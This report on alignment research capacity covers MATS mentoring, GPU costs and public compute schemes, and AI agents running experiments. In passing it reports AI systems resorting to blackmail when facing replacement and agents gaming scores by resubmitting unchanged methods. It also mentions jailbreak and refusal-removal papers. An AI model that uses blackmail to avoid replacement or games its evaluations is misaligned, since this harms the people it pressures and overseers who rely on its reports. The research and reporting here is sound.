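Research managers are meant to take over some of mentors' routine supervision work. After the winter 2023–24 cohort, mentors told MATS how much research management had helped them. Their median estimates were that it saved four productive hours, let them accomplish 10% more, and was worth $3,000. Mentors in that cohort had about three fellows each. At the current minimum of an hour a week per fellow, their meetings would have taken about 36 hours, so saving four hours is useful but doesn't greatly change the workload. If a mentor used a 10% gain to train 10% more people equally well, growth in the model would rise from 6% to about 7%.

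The mentors' answers don't cover what the managers did for fellows, so the full benefit may be larger. A research manager doesn't have to be a great researcher, which should widen the choice of candidates, but *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes research managers as particularly hard to find. A manager who can tell that a project is behind schedule may also be unable to judge whether it's still worth finishing.

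Group supervision looks more promising. Fellows in the Anthropic stream at MATS share infrastructure and often work in teams, some of which meet daily without a mentor. Each project has one main mentor who makes the important decisions, and other mentors join when needed. A biosecurity mentor who runs a university research group expects fellows to also get roughly weekly feedback from a postdoc or doctoral student. In the 2024 survey, 82% of alumni said their peers were the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, compared with 72% for mentorship. Fellows can evidently learn a good deal from one another, but this works best when they study related problems, so it may be harder to arrange for someone with an unusual idea.

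Recruiting senior researchers could add mentors without the long wait. Kidd's plans for 2026 and beyond included a one- or two-year residency for them. This would be a change for MATS, where only 10% of the winter 2023–24 cohort had a doctorate. Senior researchers can already supervise, but they would take up some mentors' time learning about alignment before they could mentor others.

Teichman's interviewees said that a three-month project is often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. The extension helps by giving fellows up to another year to work more independently. Some employers wanted the option of a four-week trial, which would let them assess four or five times as many candidates. That would help with hiring but produce much less research.

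According to Teichman, employers put most weight on having worked with a candidate or on a recommendation from someone they trust. They find ordinary academic references of little use, since professors praise nearly all their students. Relying on referrals makes sense for an employer who must avoid a bad hire, but it disadvantages people who have never worked near the field's established groups. A good researcher in a country with no alignment organisations may have nobody to vouch for them.

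More objective tests may not fix this. In *MATS fellow selection*, coding test scores helped predict who got in but not how mentors later rated them. Everything in the application together explained 8% to 34% of the variation in those ratings, depending on the cohort. The programme had already rejected most applicants, so the remaining fellows were probably quite similar, and the tests might do better at separating them from the rejected applicants. Still, the results give some reason to value evidence from working with a person. Teichman's interviewees suggested that mentors write a standard evaluation of every fellow, covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. Fellows without the right social connections would then at least leave with a reference that employers trust.

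Companies also strongly influence what fellows study. Anthropic's mentors pitch projects that fit the company's research priorities, and fellows choose among these and help shape them. OpenAI asks for independent research but names priority areas. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) notes that OpenAI announced the programme hours after The New Yorker reported that the company had dissolved two of its internal safety teams. An outside fellowship can't fully replace such a team, because fellows have no access to internal systems and leave after five months.

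Company projects can still produce results that are useful to others even when they reflect badly on the company. Anthropic's fellows tested 16 models in simulated workplaces and found that models from across the industry sometimes resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement. Fellows mostly use open models and public APIs, so other groups can often repeat their experiments. Problems that no company wants to work on are a greater concern, because a fellow who depends on a company mentor has little chance to study them.

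Hiring fellows after the programme can strengthen this influence. A fellow who joins Anthropic may be mentoring there in a few years, on topics the company has chosen. That gives the field more mentors, but it doesn't help a university group whose best student has just left. MATS is less dependent on any one company because it draws mentors from many organisations, and some mentors let fellows propose their own topics. Its breadth also depends on the small group of advisers who rate the mentors, and several of these advisers work at the organisations that supply the mentors.

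## How much compute does alignment research need?

Some alignment projects need only a laptop, while others need more GPUs than most university groups can get. The need depends mainly on whether the researchers train models or only study them, and on how large the models are. Exact figures are scarce. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, examined 6,517 papers on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind systems such as chatbots. Only about 17% stated how many GPUs the researchers had used. The published figures also tend to be too low. For 140 papers, the team compared the stated number with the number the first author reported in a survey, which was higher in 46% of cases and lower in 15%.

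### From a laptop to a cluster

Mathematical theory needs the least compute. Someone who works out why a training method succeeds, as Aram Ebtekar did for inoculation prompting, may use no GPUs. Theorists are starting to need more compute, because some, including those at Resolution, now want AI systems to help with proofs.

When researchers test a model through an API, the model runs on its owner's computers and the researchers pay to use it. Zhang and colleagues had more than 70,000 answers to grade for each model. At a hypothetical 0.2 cents an answer, the grading would cost about $140 a model, and at 2 cents, about $1,400. Tests in which a model works by itself for days cost more. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) allowed $3,000 in API credits for six days of an AI agent's work.

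For interpretability research, a group has to load an open-weight model into the memory of GPUs it owns or rents. Each parameter usually takes two bytes, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs 16 gigabytes and fits on a good desktop GPU. A model with 72 billion needs 144 gigabytes, which requires at least two of the larger GPUs used in data centres. Gupta and colleagues used only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, which also deals with models' internal states, needed only about 112 productive hours.

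Fine-tuning takes more memory, because the computer must also track how to adjust each parameter. Fine-tuning a small model can still take little compute. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, compared methods for training ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattery, out of models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They allowed each method about 30 minutes on one H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. They scored roughly 150 methods for each misbehaviour, or about 75 GPU-hours of training per misbehaviour and 750 in total.

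In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Producing the answers takes a lot of GPU time. Published totals for alignment work of this kind are hard to find, so the figures here are hypothetical. Suppose a group wants to know whether a change in the scoring makes a model cheat less. It does five training runs with the old scoring and five with the new, and each run uses eight H100s for 50 hours. The ten runs take 4,000 GPU-hours, or about three weeks if they run one after another on the same eight GPUs.

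Training a language model from scratch usually takes the most compute. Alignment researchers have a reason to do it, because a model's behaviour may depend on the text it first learned from. In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) extrapolated from a few timed training steps to estimate how long it would take to repeat the training of several well-known models on hardware available to academics. With eight H100 GPUs, training the language model Pythia would take four days at 1 billion parameters, 15 days at 2.8 billion and 32 days at 6.9 billion. Newer models of the same size usually learn from far more text, so they would take longer.

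Khandelwal and colleagues also found that skilled engineering can save a lot of compute. On four A100s, an older Nvidia chip, training the 1-billion-parameter Pythia took 41 days with ordinary settings and 18 with the best combination they found. A group that can't afford more GPUs might therefore gain as much from an engineer who knows how to tune the ones it has.

### What eight GPUs for three weeks cost

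Eight H100s running continuously for three weeks give 8 × 24 × 21 = 4,032 GPU-hours. That is enough for the ten reinforcement learning runs above, or for training the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model once, but not the 6.9-billion-parameter one.

The price of an H100 depends on where the group rents it. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a mid-October price of $2.74 per GPU-hour from an index of actual transactions, and a median of $3.53 across 36 advertised offers. The cloud company Nebius set its price for H100s without a reservation at $4.50 from 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. Amazon Web Services charges $5.97 for H100s that customers reserve and pay for in advance, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated this October).

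| Source of the price | Per GPU-hour | 4,032 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Index of transactions | $2.74 | $11,048 |
| Median advertised offer | $3.53 | $14,233 |
| Nebius, without a reservation | $4.50 | $18,144 |
| Amazon Web Services, reserved | $5.97 | $24,071 |

The most expensive of these options costs more than twice as much as the cheapest, so a university that restricts its staff to one large supplier may halve the compute a grant can buy. For comparison, a MATS fellow's stipend for 12 weeks is $19,200. Most funded groups can afford one such project, but six students who each ran four a year would need between $265,000 and $578,000.

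These prices are based on the GPUs doing useful work the whole time. If a group wasted the same share of its GPU-hours as *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* did, only about 1,500 of the 4,032 GPU-hours would be useful.

H100 rental prices have also risen, although the chip went on sale in 2022 and older chips normally get cheaper. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites market data showing a 35% increase since January 2026. At that rate, a group that budgeted $10,000 in January would have needed $13,500 for the same compute when the article appeared. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, suppliers in early 2026 had no GPUs of any type left to rent on demand. A group with a new grant therefore can't always get compute within days.

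### What researchers said they lacked

The best-known survey on this question is from 2022, before ChatGPT was released. CSET (the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University) asked AI researchers in the United States what their work depended on and published the results in *The Main Resource is the Human* (2023). *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita et al., 2024) reports 410 complete and 123 partial responses. About two-thirds of those who completed the survey worked in academia.

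In the survey, 90% of respondents rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to the success of their most significant recent project, and 52% gave large amounts of compute the same rating. If their budget doubled, 52% would first hire people and about a fifth would first buy compute. Heavy users of compute were more worried about future access to it, and the academics among them worried most.

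The survey team had email addresses for about 31,000 people. If all of them received an invitation, fewer than 2% replied, and nobody knows how the rest would have answered. The survey also covered AI in general, and computer vision was the most common field among respondents, so the results may not describe people who study the behaviour of large language models.

*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined 650 notable AI models and identified those that had used the most compute for their time. Academic groups built about 65% of these large models in the early 2010s, but only about 10% in the early 2020s. At the NeurIPS conference in 2021, teams with industry authors reported using hardware about five times as powerful as other teams' hardware.

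Gelles and colleagues, by contrast, found no meaningful difference between academic and industry researchers in GPU-hours. The two results are compatible because GPU-hours don't account for differences in chip speed. An A100 can do about 310 trillion calculations a second and a desktop RTX 3090 about 70 trillion, so two researchers could each report 1,000 GPU-hours even though one had done over four times as much computing.

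In April 2024, Khandelwal and colleagues asked 50 academics at 35 institutions what compute they could use for their projects. A typical respondent had four GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's cluster 3 out of 5 or lower, and one described waits of two or three days for a GPU. Access varied widely, from a professor with four desktop GPUs at an American liberal arts college to a Swiss respondent expecting a national cluster of 10,000 H100s.

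Four GPUs provide less compute than one might expect. Training the smallest Pythia model mentioned above takes 18 days on four A100s and four days on eight H100s. At that ratio, the three-week project would take more than 13 weeks on four A100s, even if nobody else needed them.

Khandelwal and colleagues recruited survey respondents through Twitter, Slack and word of mouth, so people with complaints may have been more likely to reply. The hardware has also changed since then. Still, *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (November 2026) relies on their survey to describe the compute academics have.

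Most of the newer evidence concerns published papers. Hao and colleagues surveyed 229 first authors and analysed papers from 2022 to 2024. Accepted papers used a median of four GPUs, which matches the earlier survey. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) covers 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language processing. Among those from 2020 to 2023 that gave enough detail, the fifth with the most powerful hardware had at least 84% of the total GPU capability but at most 32% of the citations. When the analysis controlled for year, topic and conference, ten times as much hardware was associated with a rise of only 3.5 percentile points in citations.

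A group evidently doesn't need a large cluster to write an influential paper. But citations are a poor guide to whether an alignment method works, and the study measured how powerful the hardware was, not how long it ran. None of this research looked at alignment researchers separately.

### The projects people never start

A study of finished projects misses the ones nobody started. Suppose a student has ten good questions in mind, but four need a cluster the student can't use. The student picks one of the other six, finishes the project, and later says in a survey that its success depended mostly on skill. The answer is honest, but the student chose that project partly because compute wouldn't be a problem.

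One respondent in 2022 described doing this: "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things." In the previous two years, 43% of respondents had never rejected a project for lack of compute, but 76% had at least sometimes revised one for that reason. The survey's questions about rejected and revised projects measure only part of the problem, because a researcher who long ago stopped thinking about large models has nothing to reject.

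Besiroglu and colleagues found signs of such a shift across machine learning. In its 25 largest areas, a 10% rise in words such as "GPU" and "large-scale" in abstracts coincided with a 1.7% fall in the share of papers by purely academic teams. Researchers also turned to models that companies had released. The number of NeurIPS papers about BERT, a language model that Google made freely available, more than tripled between 2019 and 2021.

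Avoiding compute-heavy projects isn't necessarily a loss. The respondent who did so also thought there were several lifetimes' worth of other projects. In alignment, the danger is that questions needing little compute may not be the ones that matter most for highly capable systems. Interpretability has more conference papers than any other safety topic, and a group can do much of it with one or two GPUs. Its low compute requirements may be part of its appeal, though many researchers also think the topic is important.

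A funder could test for this by asking applicants what they would study with ten times the compute, then giving it to a random half of those whose answers looked promising. If the half that received it changed topics and the others didn't, compute had been a limit, regardless of what they had said in surveys. The change might take time, since people who have always worked on small models would have to learn to train large ones. Gelles and colleagues warn that heavy users would be the quickest to take up new compute, which could widen the gap between them and everyone else.

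### Do results from small models hold for large ones?

Most university groups can afford to train only small models, so the value of their work depends partly on whether their results carry over to larger ones. Chen, Wen and Kirchner found that theirs did. They took the best training method for each of the ten kinds of misbehaviour and applied it to a model between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. In all ten cases, the larger model also improved on a test they had not used in searching for the methods.

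That is a modest increase in size, since a model 4.7 times as large as one with 2 billion parameters still has fewer than 10 billion. The same team also reduced misbehaviour in models of 32 and 72 billion parameters, and in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. But it searched for those methods on the large models themselves, so the results don't show that a method found on a small model would have worked on them.

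The opposing argument is that some failures don't appear in small models. The team excluded tests on which the small model scored close to zero, because such a score may mean only that the model lacks the ability the test requires. For example, researchers can't study how a model hides its plans if it can't plan. The team also warns that some failures may appear only when an agent works for days, and that others may look too minor in weak models for anyone to build a test for them. A university group with only small models could do excellent research for years without encountering these failures.

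Whether small models are good enough for alignment research probably depends on the failure being studied. Small models already give in to users' mistaken opinions, so a remedy that works on them may well carry over to larger models. But they may be of little use, or even misleading, for studying deliberate deception by a capable agent, because researchers have to train them to imitate the behaviour.

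Groups can repeat an experiment at several model sizes to see whether the effect shrinks. The compute needed to train on a given amount of text is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. If a run at 2 billion parameters takes one unit of compute, runs at 8, 32 and 72 billion take 4, 16 and 36. The largest run accounts for 63% of the total, so it makes sense to do it last, and only for results that have held at the smaller sizes.

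### When AI agents run the experiments

Until recently, a group with spare GPUs still needed people to write the code, start the runs and interpret the results. AI agents, which also need compute, can now do much of this work. At the $4 an hour that Chen, Wen and Kirchner report for API use, running one agent around the clock for a year would cost about $35,000, less than the $40,000 annual stipend that Open Philanthropy paid its doctoral fellows. A group that used to need only a laptop could spend about $35,000 a year on compute if it wanted agents to help.

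Chen, Wen and Kirchner worked within Anthropic and its fellows programme, and compared methods proposed by agents built on Claude Opus 4.8. For each kind of misbehaviour, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each would propose a method, write a short paper on it before seeing any results, and train the model once another AI system had approved the code. A separate program tested the trained model and posted the score for all five to see.

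The score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

share closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

Each misbehaviour had three to five benchmarks. Progress on each was measured as the share of the gap to a perfect score of 1 that was closed, so a model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 0.33 but the geometric mean is zero, so the agents couldn't do well by fixing one benchmark and ignoring the rest.

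The agents' best methods reduced all ten kinds of misbehaviour. The team also paid 28 researchers $150 an hour to spend up to eight hours on an idea. The researchers had an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, and their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten kinds of misbehaviour. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human one, after an average of 6.4 hours.

The comparison is biased in the agents' favour. They could learn from each result and try again, while each researcher had to submit an idea without seeing it tested. The agents' score is also the best of about 150, and the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be partly luck. The paper acknowledges both points and doesn't treat the comparison as a direct contest.

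Cost is a fairer basis for comparison. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would use $960 of API credits. The 75 hours of training would cost about $405 at Nebius's October price of $5.40 an hour for an H200, not counting the time for tests. The total, about $1,365, is close to the $1,200 that one researcher would earn for eight hours. It would pay for about 150 tested methods, compared with one untested idea from the researcher.

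The agents' success has some limits. They cheated in 2.4% of the 1,601 attempts that the team monitored, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. The check for side effects was also fairly weak, because it could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points on a test of how well models follow instructions. All ten chosen methods passed, although all of them lowered the score on that test, five by 9.5 to 12 points. A company might not accept drops that large in a product.

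The most ambitious test used a weaker model to train a stronger one. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training examples on an early version of Opus 4.8 from before most of its alignment training. The best set, of about 2,400 examples, brought the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. The score covers only the ten kinds of misbehaviour that Sonnet was trying to reduce, so it doesn't show that 2,400 examples can replace a company's full alignment training.

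### Research without a score

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents a harder task. They took the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and asked an agent to answer each one and write a paper on it. The agent had six days, API credits, GPU credits, and full web access, but it could not have found the answers online. The original authors, who knew the answers they had reached themselves, then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

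The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors firmly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents proposed sensible ideas, much like the authors' own, but dismissed them after tests on small, artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never changed course after that. AI reviewers repeatedly pointed out many of the faults that human reviewers later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats to their findings.

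Both agents finished with more than half their API budget unspent, so more compute would not have made these projects succeed. The agents lacked the judgement to see that an approach had failed and that they still had time to try another.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach to the question. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had similar results, so the failures weren't unique to one model. Newer models may do better, and the team plans to test some.

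Both teams mainly used Claude Opus 4.8, so their results probably differed more because of the task than the model. In one study, a program scored every attempt within the hour, while in the other, the agents had to decide for themselves what counted as a good answer.

### Do agents save senior researchers' time?

Agents can relieve the shortage of senior judgement where a trustworthy score exists. Chen, Wen and Kirchner also started 30 runs from the human researchers' ideas, and these did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction, so experienced guidance on methods seems to have added little. But people had written the literature that all the runs could draw on, chosen the ten problems, and checked the benchmarks by hand.

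The saving depends on how many results a person has to check. Suppose a proper check takes a senior researcher two hours. If the score is reliable, they can check only the best three of 150 methods, which takes six hours. If it isn't, they would have to check all 150, which would take 300 hours, or more than seven working weeks, even though the agents produced the methods in two days. A full paper takes longer to check. Kirgis and colleagues say they studied only two papers because reviews as thorough as theirs take experts days.

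Many of the problems that matter most for highly capable systems can't be scored reliably. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents could produce convincing research on such problems with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then trust a misaligned system, even if no agent had tried to deceive anyone. Geoffrey Irving, one of the paper's four authors, doesn't oppose automating research, and his nonprofit Resolution plans to automate much of its own.

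The claim about unnoticed errors rests on argument rather than measurement. The authors who reviewed the agents' papers for Kirgis and colleagues spotted the faults, but they had already spent months on the same questions. A reviewer with only an afternoon might have missed some of them.

In interviews by MATS in late 2025, organisations said that senior engineers got far more out of AI agents than junior ones did. Senior engineers could recognise and correct badly designed code from an agent, while junior engineers often accepted it and somebody had to rewrite it later. Giving every junior researcher five agents could therefore create more work for their supervisors.

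For now, AI agents probably save senior researchers time on problems with good benchmarks and take up more of their time on other problems. To benefit from cheap automated research, the field should have some senior researchers build better benchmarks, because one reliable benchmark can save them from checking thousands of results by hand.

In the longer term, agents could reduce the supply of mentors. If they do the work that juniors now learn from, groups may take on fewer juniors. In the earlier model of mentor supply, cutting trainees per mentor from four to two a year would reduce annual growth in the number of mentors from 6% to zero. Growth would be higher if juniors who direct agents develop judgement faster than those who run every experiment themselves, and lower if they never learn to recognise agents' mistakes.

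## How do university groups get compute and access to models?

A group that can't afford to rent GPUs can ask its university, a national facility, a charity or a company for help. Most of these sources give computing time or credits instead of money, so the group still needs separate funding for salaries. Access to models is a separate problem, because having GPUs doesn't give a group access to a closed model's weights.

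### Universities and national facilities

University clusters vary widely. Researchers affiliated with Stanford's institute for human-centred AI share 40 H100s, according to Stanford Computer Science's *HAI Compute Cluster*. A project that needs eight GPUs for three weeks would use a fifth of them. Harvard's Kempner Institute has 384 H100s and 144 A100s, and faculty across the university can apply to use up to 64 GPUs for up to 30 days. The maximum allocation is about 46,000 GPU-hours, enough for eleven projects of that size. The institute wants projects that are ready to scale up, so applicants presumably need a method that already works on a smaller machine.

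National facilities also serve researchers whose universities have nothing comparable. The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in January 2024. The National Science Foundation (NSF) leads it with 13 federal agencies and 28 private contributors, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*. In Britain, the AI Research Resource includes Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, and Zenith in Cambridge. The funding body UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) awards time on both.

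| Scheme | Who may apply | How much | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR start-up project | US researchers and educators | A small, capped amount | Award within 2 weeks |
| NAIRR research project | US researchers and educators | No fixed upper limit | Decision in about 6 to 11 weeks |
| UK Gateway route | UK researchers in universities, companies and other organisations | Up to 10,000 GPU-hours, for use within 3 months | Access in about a month |
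| UK Open Access route | UK researchers in the government's priority sciences | 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours over 6 or 12 months | Start at least 5 weeks after the deadline |

The two-week figure for start-up projects comes from Texas Tech University's *Requesting Resources via the NAIRR Pilot* (2025), which also says that a full request needs a three-page proposal. The slower figure is inferred from the monthly deadlines in the 2024 version of NAIRR's *Frequently Asked Questions* and may have changed. According to Granted AI, a grant-listing site, NAIRR also accepts nonprofits, federal agencies and start-ups with federal funding. Applicants can get help at NAIRR's office hours, according to San Diego State University (SDSU), and some universities have their own staff who help with applications.

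Gateway is the easier of the two British routes to use. Its 10,000 GPU-hours would keep four or five GPUs busy for three months, enough for about two and a half of the three-week projects. According to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, a staff member lightly reviews each application and places it in one of three tiers. Every two weeks UKRI gives out whatever time is free, starting with the top tier and favouring people who have never used the machines. If there isn't enough for everyone, it chooses partly at random. A project's leader must have a contract that outlasts the project, which probably excludes most students, though research software engineers can lead one.

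Neither country sets this time aside for alignment. UKRI's examples of suitable Gateway projects include algorithms that resist hostile inputs and explain their decisions, so much safety work should qualify. Applicants also have to show how the project supports the government's industrial strategy or another policy priority. An Open Access award at the upper limit would keep 160 GPUs running for a year, but alignment work is harder to fit into this route. Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* lists the route's priorities as subjects such as materials, nuclear fusion, medical research and AI-driven discovery, and a study of reward hacking doesn't clearly belong to any of them.

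UKRI has also offered awards between these sizes, of 50,000 to 150,000 GPU-hours, in a call that closed in January 2026. The indicative budget for these awards was 2 million GPU-hours, enough for 13 to 40 projects across all subjects.

NAIRR supports a similarly wide range of research. Of the five projects NSF highlights for the program's second anniversary, two concern the security or inner workings of language models. The other three deal with crop pests, cervical cancer treatment and untying knots.

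NAIRR's future looks more secure than it did a year ago. The pilot was due to end in January 2026, as GovExec (2026) reports, but NSF is making it permanent. The San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026) will receive $35 million over five years to run an operations centre that will manage the national portal and provide user support and training. NSF has also announced a $100 million programme of state and regional hubs.

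### The Center for AI Safety's cluster

The nonprofit Center for AI Safety runs a cluster only for safety research. *CAIS Compute Cluster Resources and Documentation* lists 32 machines with eight A100s each, or 256 GPUs. Another copy of the centre's web page gives 80 A100s. The cluster may have shrunk, or somebody may have confused the number of GPUs with the 80 gigabytes of memory in each one.

Most university groups probably can't get access to the Center for AI Safety's compute cluster at present. According to an undated application form, the cluster is primarily for professors and applications are closed. By September 2025, the centre was taking new outside applications only from researchers with AI safety grants from Schmidt Sciences. A user guide with login instructions was still online in July 2026, so the cluster was probably still running then.

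Schmidt Sciences' newer grantees may not need to find compute elsewhere. Applicants to its 2026 programme could request either money for compute or time on Schmidt Sciences' own machines. Schmidt Sciences also offers API credits and help from professional software engineers, which few compute schemes do.

To use the Center for AI Safety's cluster, a PI submits a project for approval and can add up to four collaborators, or more if the staff agree. There are three review points a year, in about February, June and October, soon after the main machine-learning conference deadlines. The PI can request access for one or two of the four-month periods between reviews and must report on the research at each review point. When the time runs out, the centre looks at what the team has produced before it grants more. Early-career researchers and people on training programmes usually get an account restricted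 to part of the cluster.

The centre refuses projects that improve a model's general capabilities, even when the improvement would make the model safer. For example, it would refuse a method that makes a model reason more accurately and so give fewer dangerous wrong answers. This rule keeps ordinary machine-learning projects that only mention safety in their abstracts off the cluster, but it also excludes some work that its supporters would call alignment.

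Approved projects have no limit on GPU-hours, which suits a group that can't predict how many runs it will need. But every job waits in a queue. The scheduling software, SLURM, ranks jobs by size, waiting time, and how much compute the group has already used compared with others. Jobs that need many GPUs drop down the queue, and a group that requests more GPUs than its job needs loses priority faster. Staff can move a job up, but before conference deadlines a group may be unable to reserve GPUs at all.

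A job can run for at most 48 hours unless staff approve a longer one. This matters little for a short fine-tuning run, but the 18-day training of Pythia on four A100s would take at least nine jobs, each having to save its progress for the next. Staff answer questions on a Slack help desk and keep shared copies of popular models. They can usually add a missing model within a day.

By the end of 2024, the cluster had supported about 350 researchers and 109 papers, including 77 papers that year, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #45* (2024). Running all 256 GPUs throughout 2024 would have supplied about 2.2 million GPU-hours, so those 77 papers can't have averaged much more than 29,000 each. One of the supported papers showed how to bypass the safety guardrails of GPT-4 and other models automatically. Another showed that a few hundred dollars was enough to make Meta's Llama 2 stop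 refusing harmful requests. The second team could probably have rented GPUs for that amount, so we can't assume all 109 papers needed the cluster.

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that funds work on emerging technologies, offers grants, compute and office space at hubs in San Francisco and Berlin. According to Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, its latest call closed on 31 October 2026, grants are typically $30,000 to $100,000, and review takes about three months. Individuals, teams and organisations could apply, but Foresight strongly prefers people who will work at a hub in person and considers funding-only requests only in exceptional cases. The programme could therefore suit a postdoc between jobs better than a professor who teaches in another city.

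### Credits from companies

A company can give researchers credits for its own services. In August 2026 Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company that releases open-weight models, offered up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its fine-tuning service. The company's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) calls for safety research on open-weight models. Suggested topics include when training on narrow tasks makes a model misbehave more widely, and whether early signs can predict reward hacking. Owain Evans's guess at the cost of fine-tuning for one of his team's papers was close to the $50,000 maximum.

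Credits for a service like this can save engineering time as well as money, because the company manages the GPUs. But they are less flexible than a grant, since a group can't spend them on an engineer's salary or move them to another supplier if the service doesn't support the experiment.

Companies also give compute through public programmes. Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft are partners in NAIRR, whose awards can include cloud or API credits. The cloud company Voltage Park says in *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025) that it is contributing a million H100 hours, enough for about 250 of the three-week projects. Other credits come with support such as a grant from the UK's Alignment Project or a place on a fellowship.

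### Studying a large model remotely

Some open-weight models are too large for most university groups to load. The 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 takes up 810 gigabytes, more than ten A100s can hold. The model also has to stay in memory while the researchers think about their results, so they pay for idle GPUs.

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) spreads that cost by keeping models loaded for many researchers to share. NSF gave Northeastern University in Boston $9 million to create it, according to NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*. NCSA, a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois, supplies the computing power.

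*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Prakash and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers can run experiments on models hosted on remote servers. A researcher writes ordinary Python code on a laptop using NNsight, a free software library. The code specifies a prompt, which of the model's internal activations to read or change, and which results to keep. NNsight turns this into a list of operations called an intervention graph and sends it to NDIF. NDIF's servers run the model, make the changes at the specified points, and return the results.

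A researcher who wants to know where in a model a misleading hint takes effect can run the same question with and without the hint, then copy one layer's activations from the clean run into the misled one. If the model then answers correctly, that layer probably carries the hint's influence. NDIF would let a small group repeat this for every layer without owning a GPU, on a model about fifty times as large as those that Gupta and colleagues used for a similar question.

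Anyone can register for a free NDIF key without a research proposal. The service hosts several sizes of Llama 3.1 and a 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. It can also load other models on demand, including checkpoints, which are copies saved partway through training. NDIF's team includes software engineers and an outreach manager. The service is built for running models, so a group that wants to do weeks of reinforcement learning still needs its own GPUs.

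The National Research Platform, a US academic computing network, offers researchers and educators a simpler option, free API access to a changing selection of open-weight models (*Hosted LLMs*). This would be enough to test what models say or to use one model to grade another.

### What each level of access permits

Two groups with the same compute can do quite different research if one can see inside the model and the other can't.

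| Access | What researchers can study | What they still can't study |
|---|---|---|
| API to a closed model | How the model answers, and which prompts make it misbehave | What happens inside it |
| Fine-tuning service for a closed model | How extra training examples change its behaviour | What those examples changed inside it |
| Remote access to an open model's internals | Which activations cause a behaviour | The effects of long training runs |
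| Downloaded weights | Any kind of further training, and whether safeguards survive tampering | Which of the original training data caused a behaviour |
| Weights, training data and checkpoints | How a behaviour developed during training | Failures that appear only in more capable models |
| Work inside a frontier company | Unreleased models and how the company trained them | Whether outsiders can repeat the result |

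API credits let researchers show that a model misbehaves, but seldom let them find out why. For example, a model that refuses to help with a dangerous request may lack the knowledge or may have learned to withhold it. Researchers who have the weights can try to train the refusal away and see whether the knowledge is there. Thinking Machines suggests this kind of test for open-weight models.

Researchers also have trouble interpreting test results when they can't see a model's training data. If a model behaves perfectly on a published test for deception, it may be honest, or the test and its answers may have been in its training data. Researchers who download the weights usually still can't check, because few developers publish the data. Pythia's developers published both the data and checkpoints, which is one reason researchers still use such an old model.

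Companies also withdraw old versions of closed models from their APIs, after which nobody outside the company can rerun experiments on them. If one team reports that a model cheats on 20% of tasks and a second team finds 10% on its replacement, the second team can't tell whether the first result was wrong or the model had changed. Publishing all of a model's answers lets others check the original analysis, but not try a new prompt. Tan and colleagues partly avoided this problem by also using an open-weight model, since anyone with a copy can repeat that half of the work.

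Remote access could narrow the gap between what outsiders can study in closed models and in open ones. *NDIF resilient ecosystem* describes NNsight as a way to examine and customise a large model without holding its weights. A company could in principle use the same approach to let outsiders study a closed model's activations. The company would have to agree, and could still withdraw the model later.

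### Can a group accept credits and stay independent?

The main objection to company credits is that a group hoping for more may avoid work that would embarrass the company. The company can also steer research by choosing which projects to support, as it does with fellowships. It is hard to know how often either happens.

The strongest safeguard against dependence on a supplier is to have someone else choose the projects. OpenAI says its contribution to the Alignment Project works this way, and NAIRR has reviewers decide which projects get resources. A company can still stop contributing, but a researcher who criticises it doesn't have to ask that company for the next grant.

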